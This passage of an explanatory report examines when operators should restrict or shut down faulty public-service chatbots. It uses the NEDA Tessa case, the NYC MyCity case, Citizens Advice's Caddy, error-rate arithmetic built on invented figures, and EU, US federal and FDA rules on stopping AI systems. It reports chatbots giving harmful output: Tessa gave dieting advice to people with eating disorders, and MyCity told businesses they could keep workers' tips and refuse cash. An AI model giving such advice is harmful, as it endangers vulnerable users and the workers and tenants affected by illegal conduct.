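A similar problem can arise with legal questions when the error is in the user's account. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested a model on tax problems altered by removing facts or adding contradictory ones. The model abstained when facts were missing, but when facts contradicted each other it usually calculated a tax bill anyway, returning the answer to the unaltered problem 63% to 76% of the time. The researchers then asked the same model, in a second request, only whether facts were missing or contradictory, and withheld the answer if the model found a contradiction. This restored abstention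 in 70% to 83% of cases and reduced accuracy on sound problems by at most about five percentage points. A benefits operator could add a similar check to catch contradictions, such as when a user says she is single and later mentions her husband's wages.

### How many advisers a stop requires

If a restriction on the example chatbot sends 20% of its 10,000 weekly questions to advisers, and each question takes ten minutes, the advisers have 2,000 questions to answer and 333 hours of work a week. An adviser with 30 hours a week for contact with users can take 180 questions, so the operator needs about 11 advisers, before allowing for illness or busy days.

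With four advisers, 720 people would get help each week and about 1,280 would not. If they all kept trying, more than 5,000 would be waiting after four weeks. In practice many would give up, so the queue might shrink only because people had stopped asking.

The number of advisers depends mainly on how much the operator stops.

| What goes to advisers | Questions a week | Hours | Advisers needed |
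|---|---|---|---|
| Savings questions only | 800 | 133 | 4 to 5 |
| A fifth of all questions | 2,000 | 333 | 11 |
| Answers below a threshold like GPT-4o's | 2,830 | 472 | 16 |
| Everything, during a suspension | 10,000 | 1,667 | 56 |

Four advisers could therefore handle nearly all the savings questions but only 7% of the questions during a suspension. Before an operator sets a trigger that suspends the whole chatbot, it should check how many people its staff could help in the first week.

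Fixed answers and links cost less than advisers and can settle some questions. If they settled half of the 2,000 questions, four advisers would leave 280 people without help instead of 1,280. The operator should then give adviser appointments first to people with an urgent deadline or no money for food, because a first-come queue favours people who can wait on the phone.

A successful chatbot can also weaken the phone service that backs it up. Some people in the GOV.UK Chat pilot told the Government Digital Service that the chatbot had saved them a call to a department's call centre. DSIT lists less reliance on traditional channels among the service's benefits. If departments cut call-centre staff as calls fall, fewer people will be left to answer when the chatbot stops. They could avoid this by training some call-centre staff for other work and bringing them back to the phones at a day's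 notice.

### Tessa and the closed helpline

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, decided to close its helpline before it learned that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving dangerous advice. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that six paid employees and about 200 volunteers had handled calls from nearly 70,000 people in a year. On 31 March 2023, chief executive Liz Thompson told volunteers by email that NEDA would move to Tessa, an automated resource, according to *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (WYSU, 2023). The helpline was due to end on 1 June. Former workers said the charity was punishing staff for forming a union. NEDA denied this and cited growing demand, longer waits and legal liability.

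Tessa had good evidence behind it for a narrower purpose. Researchers had built it to deliver a prevention course to women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* says that the course had an introduction and eight conversations, and that users were told at the start that nobody monitored it in real time. The original trial had more than 700 participants, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*, a later study of another chatbot, says that Tessa's course reduced concerns about weight and shape. The trial did not compare Tessa with a helpline. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped build Tessa, said it could not offer the open-ended listening that callers might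 expect.

The version in the trial used prewritten replies, and NEDA put it on its website in February 2022. Later that year the supplier, Cass, added generative AI to all its products, Futurism reports. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called this a systems upgrade that NEDA's contract covered. Thompson said that nobody had told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would never have approved it. Either way, people were now using a version that the trial had not tested.

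NEDA had some warning in October 2022, when the head of another eating-disorder organisation sent it screenshots of Tessa telling her to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. That wording soon disappeared. Rauws said it came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team wrote it. Rauws also said that the generative feature later gave an answer that broke NEDA's guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it at once. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant.

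In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This advice can worsen an eating disorder, though many people would see it as ordinary dieting advice. Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* reports that a NEDA executive publicly called Maxwell's account a lie, then deleted her comments after seeing screenshots. A psychologist who tried Tessa got similar advice.

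NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent NEDA her screenshots. More than 2,500 people had used the chatbot by then, and outsiders could not tell how many had received dieting advice.

The helpline was due to close two days later, so users were left with a screening questionnaire and a map of resources on NEDA's website. Thompson directed people in crisis to a text line. Links and a referral do not replace a conversation with a trained volunteer. Thompson later said that the decisions about the helpline and Tessa were separate, and that NEDA had not meant to suggest a chatbot could offer the same human connection. If so, NEDA had no replacement for the helpline even while Tessa was working.

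NEDA could have kept the helpline open until Tessa had run safely for several months without needing corrections. Going back to the prewritten version might have saved the prevention course, provided Cass could still run it and someone first found out where the advice about snacks came from, but it would not have helped the people who used to call the helpline.

### Caddy and the supervised draft

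Citizens Advice, a British charity that helps people with benefits, debt and housing, worked with a government AI team to develop Caddy, a tool that uses a language model. When an adviser can't answer a client's question, they put it to Caddy, which drafts an answer with links, using only trusted sources such as GOV.UK and the charity's own guidance. A supervisor then reviews, edits and approves the draft, according to Stanford Law School. The adviser sees it only after this review, and the client always deals with a person, as SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) explains.

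If a supervisor rejects a draft or the charity switches Caddy off, the adviser can look up the rule herself while the client stays on the line. The main drawback is the extra time this takes. *Frontline services*, a British government page, reports a randomised trial in which Caddy halved the time advisers took to respond to questions. An office that used all the time saved to take on more clients would have too few advisers if Caddy stopped.

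In the same trial, Caddy doubled advisers' confidence in their responses, but this does not show that the responses were more accurate. The design depends on supervisors noticing errors in fluent drafts. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which doctors who saw wrong suggestions from a language model were 14 percentage points less accurate in their diagnoses, despite having been trained to use AI. Citizens Advice could measure this risk by planting errors, as in a circuit-breaker drill.

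Citizens Advice can afford Caddy's design because it already employs advisers and supervisors. The operator of the example chatbot would need 56 advisers to put a person in every conversation, plus more staff to check the drafts.

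## Whether to keep a faulty service running

An operator with little else to offer users has a reason to keep a faulty chatbot running. New York City kept MyCity running for about 22 months after journalists showed that it advised businesses to break the law. Much of the dispute over that decision depends on how many serious errors people would get with and without the chatbot, though officials and critics argued mostly in terms of principle.

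### MyCity from launch to removal

New York City launched the chatbot on 16 October 2023 as a pilot on its website for business owners. The city promised them "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, including advice on avoiding violations and fines (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, 2023). The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI services.

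Five months later The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, tested the chatbot and published the results in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024).

| Subject | What the chatbot advised | What the law required |
|---|---|---|
| Tips | An employer may take workers' tips | An employer may not, although tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Housing | A landlord need not accept tenants who pay with housing vouchers | A landlord must, except in some small buildings where the landlord or a relative lives |
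| Cash | A restaurant may refuse cash | Businesses have had to accept cash since a 2020 law |

All three errors are serious. The chatbot's answers varied, and it correctly told one reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers. But The Markup reports that when ten of its staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer. A chatbot that was right half the time would get all ten wrong in about one of every 1,000 such tests. When Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, which gives legal help to tenants, tried the chatbot, it told her that a landlord could lock a tenant out. She said the city should take it down if it could not run it responsibly and accurately.

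New York City kept its chatbot running and changed the notice on its page. A small note had warned of occasional "incorrect, harmful or biased content". A more prominent notice now called the chatbot a "beta product" and told visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. Reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, and it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*.

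Six days after the first article, New York City's chatbot still said that stores could refuse cash. It also gave the minimum wage as $15, although the wage had risen to $16 at the start of the year. Allen (2024), in *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*, reported that the city's technology office expected to "significantly mitigate inaccurate answers" as soon as the following week.

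The city improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. On 30 September 2024 it told a council hearing that errors beyond the reported cases had been rare (citymeetings.nyc, *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*, 2024). At the same hearing Matthew Fraser, the chief technology officer, confirmed plans to extend the chatbot beyond small business (citymeetings.nyc, *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities*, 2024). Four weeks later a council member asked how accurate the chatbot was and how the city tested it. The official answering mentioned improvements but gave little detail and said he needed to consult the team responsible (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024).

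Early in 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" at a press conference about a $12 billion budget gap and said it cost around half a million dollars. His spokesperson said that a member of his transition team had read the news reports and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses*. By 4 February the city had taken it down, leaving a notice on the page that the "beta test has ended" and directing visitors to the main city website.

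Mamdani gave both cost and poor quality as reasons for ending the chatbot, and the two are hard to separate. The saving was tiny compared with the budget gap, as he acknowledged, and the yearly running cost was unclear. The errors probably drew his team's attention to the chatbot, and the budget gave them an occasion to end it. No official announced an error rate that would trigger a shutdown, and without the budget gap the chatbot might have run for longer.

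### The argument for continuing

Mayor Eric Adams, whose administration had launched the chatbot, defended it at a press conference on 2 April 2024 (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2024). His argument and other officials' statements together rest on four premises.

Adams first claimed that most answers were right. When a reporter asked why the chatbot was still up "if it's so wrong", he replied that it was "wrong in some areas, and we've got to fix it". The technology office said that it had already given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers". Both statements may be true, since journalists look for questions that cause trouble. But thousands of right answers mean little without the number of wrong ones. Even if most answers were right, the chatbot could still be unreliable on a particular subject, and it seems to have been wrong nearly every time about housing vouchers. A deputy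 mayor objected that many of the test questions had nothing to do with small business. Adams then agreed that one question the chatbot had got wrong, about changes to workers' schedules, was a small-business question.

Adams also argued that use reveals faults. "You can't stay in the lab forever," he said, and "We want people to kick the tires." There is some support for this. Barnett and colleagues found that validation is only feasible in operation, and at least one business owner did report inaccuracies to a restaurant association. But testing the chatbot on 50 basic questions with known answers would probably have exposed the errors on tips, cash and the minimum wage before launch. The stronger objection is that once the city knew the chatbot was wrong about tips, each further owner who received that answer was put at risk without the city learning anything new.

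The next premise is that the operator can fix faults while the service runs. Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the mayor's chief adviser, compared the chatbot with MapQuest, an early online map service that sent drivers the wrong way and got better over time. But a driver usually notices a wrong turn within minutes, while an employer who keeps workers' tips may learn of the mistake only when they sue. Being able to fix faults in a running service also doesn't justify leaving them public, since the city's engineers could have corrected the answers about tips on a private copy while the public version refused to discuss tips. Adams accepted in principle that testing might reveal enough to "take it down altogether", but he set no limit or deadline, so the city could have kept the chatbot running after almost any result.

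Finally, the city claimed that users would fare worse without the chatbot. Maria Torres-Springer, a deputy mayor, said that small businesses "desperately want a better way to get information". Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business, had praised a service available at all hours with no wait on hold. Those are real benefits, especially for an owner who works late and can't afford a lawyer. But on vouchers, as Quartz pointed out, the city's website already had the right answer, so an owner who read it would have been better off than one who asked the chatbot. Andrew Rigie, who heads the restaurant association, told Reuters that if he has to check the answer with his lawyers, "it defeats the purpose".

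The argument depends most on this last premise. If people would do better without the chatbot, the other three premises show only that it might become useful one day, which is a reason to keep developing it but not to keep it open to the public.

### The argument for stopping

Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible". She said officials were rolling out software that was "unproven without oversight" (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*). Her criticism can be set out as three premises, some of which other critics stated more fully.

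People trust official advice. Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told Offenhartz that "There's a different level of trust that's given to government". The chatbot's page encouraged that trust by describing it as trained to provide "official NYC Business information". But people who lose an official chatbot may turn to a commercial one and trust that too. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, said at the launch of the Open Data Institute's research on general chatbots that how much people trust plausible-sounding answers is itself a risk, Computer Weekly reports. If people trust both kinds about equally, that trust is a reason to prefer whichever is more accurate.

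The city also knew of the problem. Adams said of the investigation, "We took the whole story and we gave it over to the team". From then on, the city could foresee errors on tips, housing and cash. A waiter whose employer keeps his tips has no reason to suspect a chatbot, and the city deleted most conversations within 30 days, so the city's not knowing of any injured person is a weak defence. A better objection is that the city knew of errors on particular subjects, which is a strong reason to block those subjects but a much weaker reason to shut down everything else.

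The third premise is that users never agreed to test the system. The Hill's opinion article *Our government shouldn't use the public sector as a guinea pig* argued that the city was fixing the chatbot's flaws "at the expense of real people". The city's technology office answered that the site told users about the risks of a "clearly marked pilot beta product", according to TechRadar's *A New York business chatbot is sending out some particularly bad information*. Later, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. A business owner who clicked through that notice arguably accepted some risk, but the wrong answers on tips and vouchers mainly threatened workers and tenants, who saw no notice and could not have consented.

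These premises show that New York should have stopped giving answers it knew to be illegal, but not that it should have shut down the whole service, because the service might have been giving owners better advice on permits or grants than they could find elsewhere. Other cities avoided much of this dispute by offering less from the start. Los Angeles's chief information officer told Offenhartz that its chatbots used closely curated content and did not use language models.

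### Counting serious errors with and without the chatbot

The claim that users would be worse off without a chatbot can be tested by counting. If the operator keeps the faulty example chatbot running, 300 of the week's 10,000 answers (3%) are seriously wrong.

Now suppose that the operator switches it off and everybody asks somewhere else. Of the 10,000 questions, 20% go to advisers, who are seriously wrong 1% of the time. Another 40% of users read web pages and reach a seriously wrong conclusion 4% of the time. The remaining 40% use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which is seriously wrong 8% of the time. All of these figures are invented. The overall error rate is

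0.20 × 1% + 0.40 × 4% + 0.40 × 8% = 5%

In this case, switching off the faulty chatbot raises serious errors from 300 to 500 a week, most of them from general chatbots.

The operator can also block only the faulty topic. Suppose the topic accounts for 10% of questions and the chatbot is seriously wrong on 21% of them, but its error rate on other questions is still the normal 1%. Blocked users go to the same alternatives, where the error rate is 5%.

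| What the operator does | Serious errors on the faulty topic (1,000 questions) | Serious errors on other topics (9,000 questions) | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the chatbot on | 210 | 90 | 300 | 3% |
| Switches it off | 50 | 450 | 500 | 5% |
| Blocks the faulty topic | 50 | 90 | 140 | 1.4% |

Blocking only the faulty topic works best because each question then goes to the more accurate source. The alternatives have an error rate of 5%, compared with the chatbot's 21% on the faulty topic and 1% on the others. An operator should therefore compare the chatbot's error rate with that of the alternatives on each topic.

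The same reasoning supports only a partial conclusion about MyCity, because nobody has published the error rates needed for a full comparison. On vouchers, the chatbot misled all ten staff members who asked, while the city's website had the correct information. Blocking that subject would therefore very likely have reduced errors, whatever the error rates on other subjects.

### When the result reverses

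The case for leaving the chatbot on rather than switching it off depends heavily on the invented figures. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Changed assumption | Left on | Switched off | Fewer serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | On |
| The fault is worse, and the chatbot is wrong 6% of the time | 6% | 5% | Off |
| General chatbots are wrong 2% of the time | 3% | 2.6% | Off |
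| Advisers are wrong 20% of the time | 3% | 8.8% | On |
| Advisers can take only 7% of questions, and the rest divide evenly between web pages and general chatbots | 3% | 5.7% | On |
| The operator publishes checked answers, so that 70% of users read official text (2% wrong) and only 10% use general chatbots | 3% | 2.4% | Off |

With the other figures unchanged, the two options are equally good when general chatbots are seriously wrong 3% of the time. Below that rate, switching the service off is better.

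The 1% error rate assumed for advisers is also optimistic, given how Canada's tax call centre performed, and answering 20% of the questions would take about 11 advisers at the workload assumed earlier. Switching the chatbot off looks much better when the operator has prepared a replacement. The first and last rows assume the same faulty chatbot and differ only in the fallback. If an operator defends a bad chatbot because users have nowhere else to go, that may be because the operator didn't prepare an alternative.

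Blocking one topic can also raise the overall error rate. Suppose the chatbot is wrong 3% of the time on every topic, and blocking a tenth of the questions sends those users to alternatives that are wrong 5% of the time. The overall rate then rises to 3.2%. If the fault is instead confined to one topic, and staff mistakenly block a different topic of the same size, the rate rises to 3.4%.

The alternatives may also have the same fault as the chatbot. If a savings limit changed last month, many web pages and general chatbots may still give the old one. If the alternatives were wrong 25% of the time on that topic, blocking the topic would raise the overall error rate from 3% to 3.4%, even though the operator had identified the right topic. In such a case, the operator needs to provide a checked answer along with the block.

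The count also assumes that everyone who loses the chatbot asks someone else. If 2,000 of the 10,000 gave up, and one in ten of them missed a payment as a result, 200 people would lose money. If they had all asked elsewhere, only 100 would have received seriously wrong advice. A claimant who asks nobody usually goes without. Not asking can be safer when the user is an employer who wonders whether he may keep his workers' tips, because without an answer he may well decide not to take the money.

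### How reliable general chatbots are on public services

The assumption about general chatbots matters most to the result, and the Open Data Institute's test is the most relevant evidence on it. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected text from 2,781 pages of the British government's website. They used a language model to turn the pages into 22,066 questions with expected answers, basing the style of the questions on online forum posts so that they would sound natural. They tested 11 models, scoring most of them on 7,355 of the questions and four ChatGPT models on 500.

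A second model split every answer into separate claims and checked each claim against the expected answer. The score combines two shares. Precision (P) is the share of the answer's claims that the expected answer supports. Recall (R) is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, with a maximum of 1. The score is

2PR / (P + R)

Without examples to follow, the models had average scores of 0.75 to 0.87. The typical answer was better than the average. ChatGPT 5.2, for instance, had a median of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, because a minority of very poor answers pulled the average down. Ten of the 11 models declined to answer less than 1% of the time. Someone who asks a general chatbot will therefore almost always get an answer, but will have little help in recognising a bad one.

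Some of the errors were serious. The Open Data Institute reports that one model told a pregnant woman she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. Another wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. A parent who believed this could pay for an unnecessary court case.

However, the scores can't be converted into a rate of serious errors, so an average of 0.81 does not mean that 19% of answers are dangerous. If an expected answer contains ten facts, a reply with nine correct claims and a wrong savings limit scores 0.9, even though the wrong limit could make the reader miss out on a benefit. A shorter reply with five correct claims and nothing false may do no harm, but it scores only 0.67.

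The test may also understate how well general chatbots now perform. The models answered without searching the web, which the researchers left to future work. Many chatbots now search before they answer, and newer models have come out. But searching helps only if the chatbot finds the page currently in force, and America.gov's answer on hepatitis B shows how it can fail to do so. The scoring also had weaknesses. People checked only a sample of 100 of the expected answers, and the model that judged the responses was one of the 11 being tested.

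The study therefore suggests that general chatbots make some serious errors on public services, but it can't show whether the rate is 2% or 8%. Switching off the example chatbot would be better at 2% and worse at 8%. An operator can get a better estimate by putting 200 of its own users' questions to the leading general chatbots and having staff check the answers. The estimate would still be rough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points if the true rate is 8%. A short survey of people who encounter a topic block could show where they go next.

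### What the count leaves out

Counting errors treats every serious error as equally bad. If an error on the faulty topic costs a user £2,000, perhaps because she loses a benefit for several months, and other serious errors cost £100, leaving the chatbot on would cost users £429,000 a week. Switching it off would cost them £145,000, despite causing 200 more errors, and blocking the topic would cost them £109,000. At these error rates, switching off is better than leaving on once errors on the faulty topic cost more than 2.25 times as much as the others, so a fairly modest difference in severity can change the decision.

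The count also doesn't show who was harmed. When a chatbot wrongly tells a claimant that she can't have a benefit, the person who asked loses the money. Many of MyCity's errors instead harmed people who hadn't asked the question. An employer who followed the bad advice and kept his workers' tips gained at their expense until he was caught. A landlord who turned away a tenant with a voucher might never face a complaint. An operator that surveyed only its users would miss these losses, and some of those users might report that they were satisfied. The operator has a stronger reason to block a topic when wrong answers harm people who never used the system, because neither a disclaimer nor a second opinion can protect them.

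Errors from a single system also tend to be identical. Ten advisers who misunderstand the law on vouchers will probably not all make the same mistake, so a landlord who asks two of them may notice that something is wrong. The Markup's ten staff all got the same answer from the chatbot, so a landlord would have been reassured by checking with a friend who had also used it. If hundreds of restaurants refuse cash on the same advice, owners who never used the chatbot may conclude that it is legal. However, the operator can look for a single cause and correct the error for everyone. Both points also apply to a wrong web page.

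Finally, the count gives the operator's own errors the same weight as errors made by others. Many people would say that New York was more responsible for an illegal answer from its own chatbot than for one from ChatGPT. The city writes many of the rules, offered the chatbot as a way to avoid fines, and could then have fined an owner who followed the advice. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Offenhartz that a city that uses chatbots to replace a person will "lose accountability while not getting anything in return".

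Someone who cares only about outcomes would object that losing a benefit is just as bad for a claimant when the bad advice came from elsewhere. This objection is especially strong against a public body, which is responsible for explaining its own rules. If a city shuts its chatbot to avoid blame and leaves people with worse advice, it protects itself but harms them. NEDA's users lost the chatbot Tessa just as the charity's helpline was about to close.

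The two views conflict only where users' alternatives are worse than the chatbot. When the operator knows an answer is wrong, it can usually avoid the conflict by publishing the right one. Its special responsibility for its own advice then gives it a reason to do so within hours, even if only a few people would ask that question before the next update. The same responsibility gives the operator little reason to stop the chatbot from answering on topics where it does better than anything else its users can find.

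## Who may order a stop and who must

New York City controlled the MyCity page and had the right to close it on the day The Markup published its test, but the city had no rule of its own that required it to do so.

The ability to stop an AI system, the authority to stop it and the duty to stop it are separate. Ability is the technical means to make the system stop answering, such as a setting in a control panel. Authority is the right to decide that it will stop, which can come from a job, a contract or a law. Duty is an obligation to stop it in stated circumstances, with some consequence for anyone who doesn't.

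| | Ability | Authority | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Can remove its own page or link, but may not control the software behind it | Usually yes, over its own service | Sometimes, under a law, a contract or its own policy |
| Supplier | Usually complete, if it hosts the system | Depends on the contract | Sometimes, under the contract or product-safety law |
| Regulator | Usually none | Only over the systems and activities its laws cover | Usually free to choose whether to act |
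| Court | None | Over the parties to a case that somebody has brought | Must decide the case |

A regulator or a court needs someone else to switch the system off. If the supplier is in another country, an order to the local operator may work faster, because the operator can at least remove the link to the system.

The ability to stop a system and the authority to do so can also be held by different people within one organisation. An engineer on duty on Saturday night may have the password but not the authority to close a public service, while the director who has that authority is asleep. A written delegation can solve this, for instance by letting the engineer block a topic without consulting anyone and suspend the whole system after one phone call.

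Courts have stopped government systems. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that searched official records for likely benefit fraud, violated the right to private life. Advice is harder to challenge. In US federal courts, a person who wants an order against future conduct must show that it is likely to harm her again. Someone who lost a benefit because of a chatbot and no longer trusts it will struggle to show this, although she may still be able to claim compensation.

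An order can also leave the system running. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, finalised an order against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer". Under the order, the company could keep answering legal questions but had to pay $193,000 and stop claiming that its service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence.

### A duty without a switch

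Suppose the operator of the example chatbot rents it from a supplier that hosts it. The operator's own policy requires it to block any topic on which it finds a serious fault, but under the contract only the supplier can block a topic, and it has two working days to respond to a request. Staff find the savings fault at six on Friday evening. If the supplier takes the full two days, it blocks the topic on Tuesday evening, after about 170 serious errors. About 57 of those would have occurred even without the fault.

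The operator could remove the chatbot from its website at once, but that would turn away every user to protect those asking about savings. If the supplier also offers the chatbot by phone, or other charities have put it on their own pages, people who use it there will still get the old savings limit.

The operator's contract with the supplier should let the operator itself switch off a single topic or the whole system. It should also say how quickly the supplier must act outside office hours, whether the operator pays for the service while it is off, and who keeps the records of past answers. Operators tend to negotiate price and features before launch and discover that they lack this control during the first emergency, when the supplier has little reason to hurry.

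The contract should also cover changes, because an operator can't exercise its authority over a change it doesn't know about. NEDA could take Tessa off its website, but it said it never knew the supplier had added generative AI.

### The sequence in the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act separately assigns the ability, the authority and the duty to stop systems it classes as high-risk. It calls the operator a "deployer" and the supplier a "provider". A city that commissions a system and launches it under its own name can also count as the provider, and then it has both sets of duties.

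| Article | Who acts | What they must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Supplier | Design the system so that a human overseer can disregard its output and stop it safely | Before the system goes into use |
| 26 | Operator | Suspend use and inform the supplier and the authority if normal use may present a risk | Without undue delay |
| 20 | Supplier | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules | Immediately |
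| 72 | Supplier | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Throughout its life |
| 73 | Supplier | Report serious incidents to the authority | Usually 15 days at most, or 10 after a death |
| 79 | National authority | Investigate a risky system and order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it if it breaks the rules | At most 15 working days for the company to comply |

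In the Act, "withdrawing" a system means no longer supplying it to new customers, and "recalling" it means taking it back from its operators or putting it out of use. A withdrawal alone therefore does not protect operators who already have a faulty system.

Articles 14 and 26 together give the overseer both the ability and the authority to stop the system. The supplier must provide a stop button or something similar, and the operator must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. But the duty to suspend falls on the operator as an organisation, so it still applies if the overseer hesitates.

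An operator must suspend a system when it has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Dangerous medical advice clearly creates such a risk. A tool that wrongly tells thousands of poor people they can't have a subsistence benefit probably does too, since EU law recognises a right to social assistance. Not every wrong answer meets this test, and an error that costs one user a small discount probably doesn't.

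The supplier's duty depends on whether the system complies with the Act. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the supplier must state in the instructions. If a supplier states a serious error rate of 1% and the operator measures 3%, the operator has good evidence that the system doesn't comply. Non-compliance is much harder to prove if the supplier states only a vague level of accuracy.

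Authorities are the slowest part of the sequence, so the operator's own suspension matters most in the first days. Even after an authority finishes its investigation, the company may have 15 working days to act. A system that made errors at the rate of the faulty example chatbot would make about 900 serious errors in that time. If the company doesn't act in time, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system. It can also require action against a system that complies with every rule but is still dangerous.

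The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

### Three systems tested against the high-risk list

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. An eligibility assessor that reads a claimant's file and recommends refusal is therefore high-risk, even if an official signs the letter. Systems that only do narrow or preparatory work, such as sorting documents, are not high-risk unless they profile people. A traditional benefits calculator would probably fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only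 follows rules written by people. An assessor that a charity uses for its own advice work, and not on behalf of an authority, seems to fall outside this entry in the list.

The general benefits chatbot is harder to classify. It only gives information if it explains that the savings limit is 10,000, but it comes close to evaluating a user's eligibility if it asks for her age and savings and replies that she doesn't qualify. Classification depends heavily on the supplier's stated purpose, so a supplier that describes its chatbot as "general information" has a good chance of keeping it off the list. The supplier would still have to design the chatbot so that users know they are talking to a machine, but the operator would have no duty under Article 26 to suspend it, even if it misled many claimants.

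A medical triage tool can qualify as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency healthcare triage, so a tool that ranks patients in an emergency department is high-risk from December 2027. A symptom checker for people at home may instead qualify as a medical device. EU device law requires an outside assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and this requirement makes the software high-risk under the Act from August 2028. A general chatbot that answers health questions may meet neither test if its supplier doesn't intend it for medical use.

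The Act's duties therefore apply more fully to systems that assist official decisions than to systems that advise the public, although wrong advice can harm a claimant just as much.

### Federal agencies in the United States

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which applies to US federal agencies. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on health and on a person's access to housing, credit, employment or government services.

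A model that recommends stopping a disability payment would clearly qualify under the definition. It is less clear that America.gov would. An agency that runs a website chatbot can argue that the chatbot's answers inform people and are not the principal basis for any decision. But a parent might refuse a vaccine mainly because of what the chatbot told her, and that action has a significant effect on health. The definition allows both readings, and the agency makes the first judgement about its own system.

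Under the memorandum, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must test a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who work with it, provide human oversight and offer people a remedy. They also need a plan to suspend any system that does not perform at an appropriate level until they have fixed it. If they can't reduce the risk properly, they must stop using the system. The memorandum creates a duty to stop, but each agency decides what level of performance is appropriate.

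An agency can avoid the minimum practices in two ways. Its chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system by finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work. The officer must track the waiver, review it every year and report it to the budget office. A pilot can also be exempt if it is small, limited in time and registered with the chief AI officer. The pilot exemption makes sense for a real trial with willing participants, but it would make less sense for a public chatbot that carried a "beta" label for years, as MyCity did, although the memorandum does not apply to cities.

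### Recalling medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the word "recall" for correcting a medical device as well as for removing it. A software update that repairs a dangerous fault can therefore be a recall even if the hospital never stops using the program. The agency sorts recalls by danger, and the most serious class covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

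The manufacturer can stop its own device, and it starts most recalls. If it corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, it must report this to the FDA within ten working days. When the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm or death, it can order the manufacturer to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals and clinicians which product to stop using. After giving the manufacturer a chance to be heard, the FDA can order a recall.

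These rules apply only to devices, and a 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinicians. To be excluded, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information and make recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for each one. A tool that gives a doctor several treatment options with links to the guidelines may well be outside the FDA's control. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance further, saying it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

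The exclusion assumes that the professional will catch mistakes. In the trial, wrong suggestions made trained doctors 14 percentage points less accurate, which gives reason to doubt that assumption. If such a tool goes wrong, its supplier has no duty to report a recall, so a hospital depends on its contract to find out about one.

Software that advises patients directly doesn't fit the exclusion, because the advice doesn't go through a professional. It may still fall outside the rules if it offers only general health information, or if the supplier doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment.

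It is unclear whether the FDA has authority over Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah. The FDA declined to comment on the programme and said the matter fell outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. But ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that some experts believe the company has moved into an area the agency is supposed to oversee, and that Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission. If the FDA stays out, the power to stop the system lies mainly with the state.

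### Permission in stages

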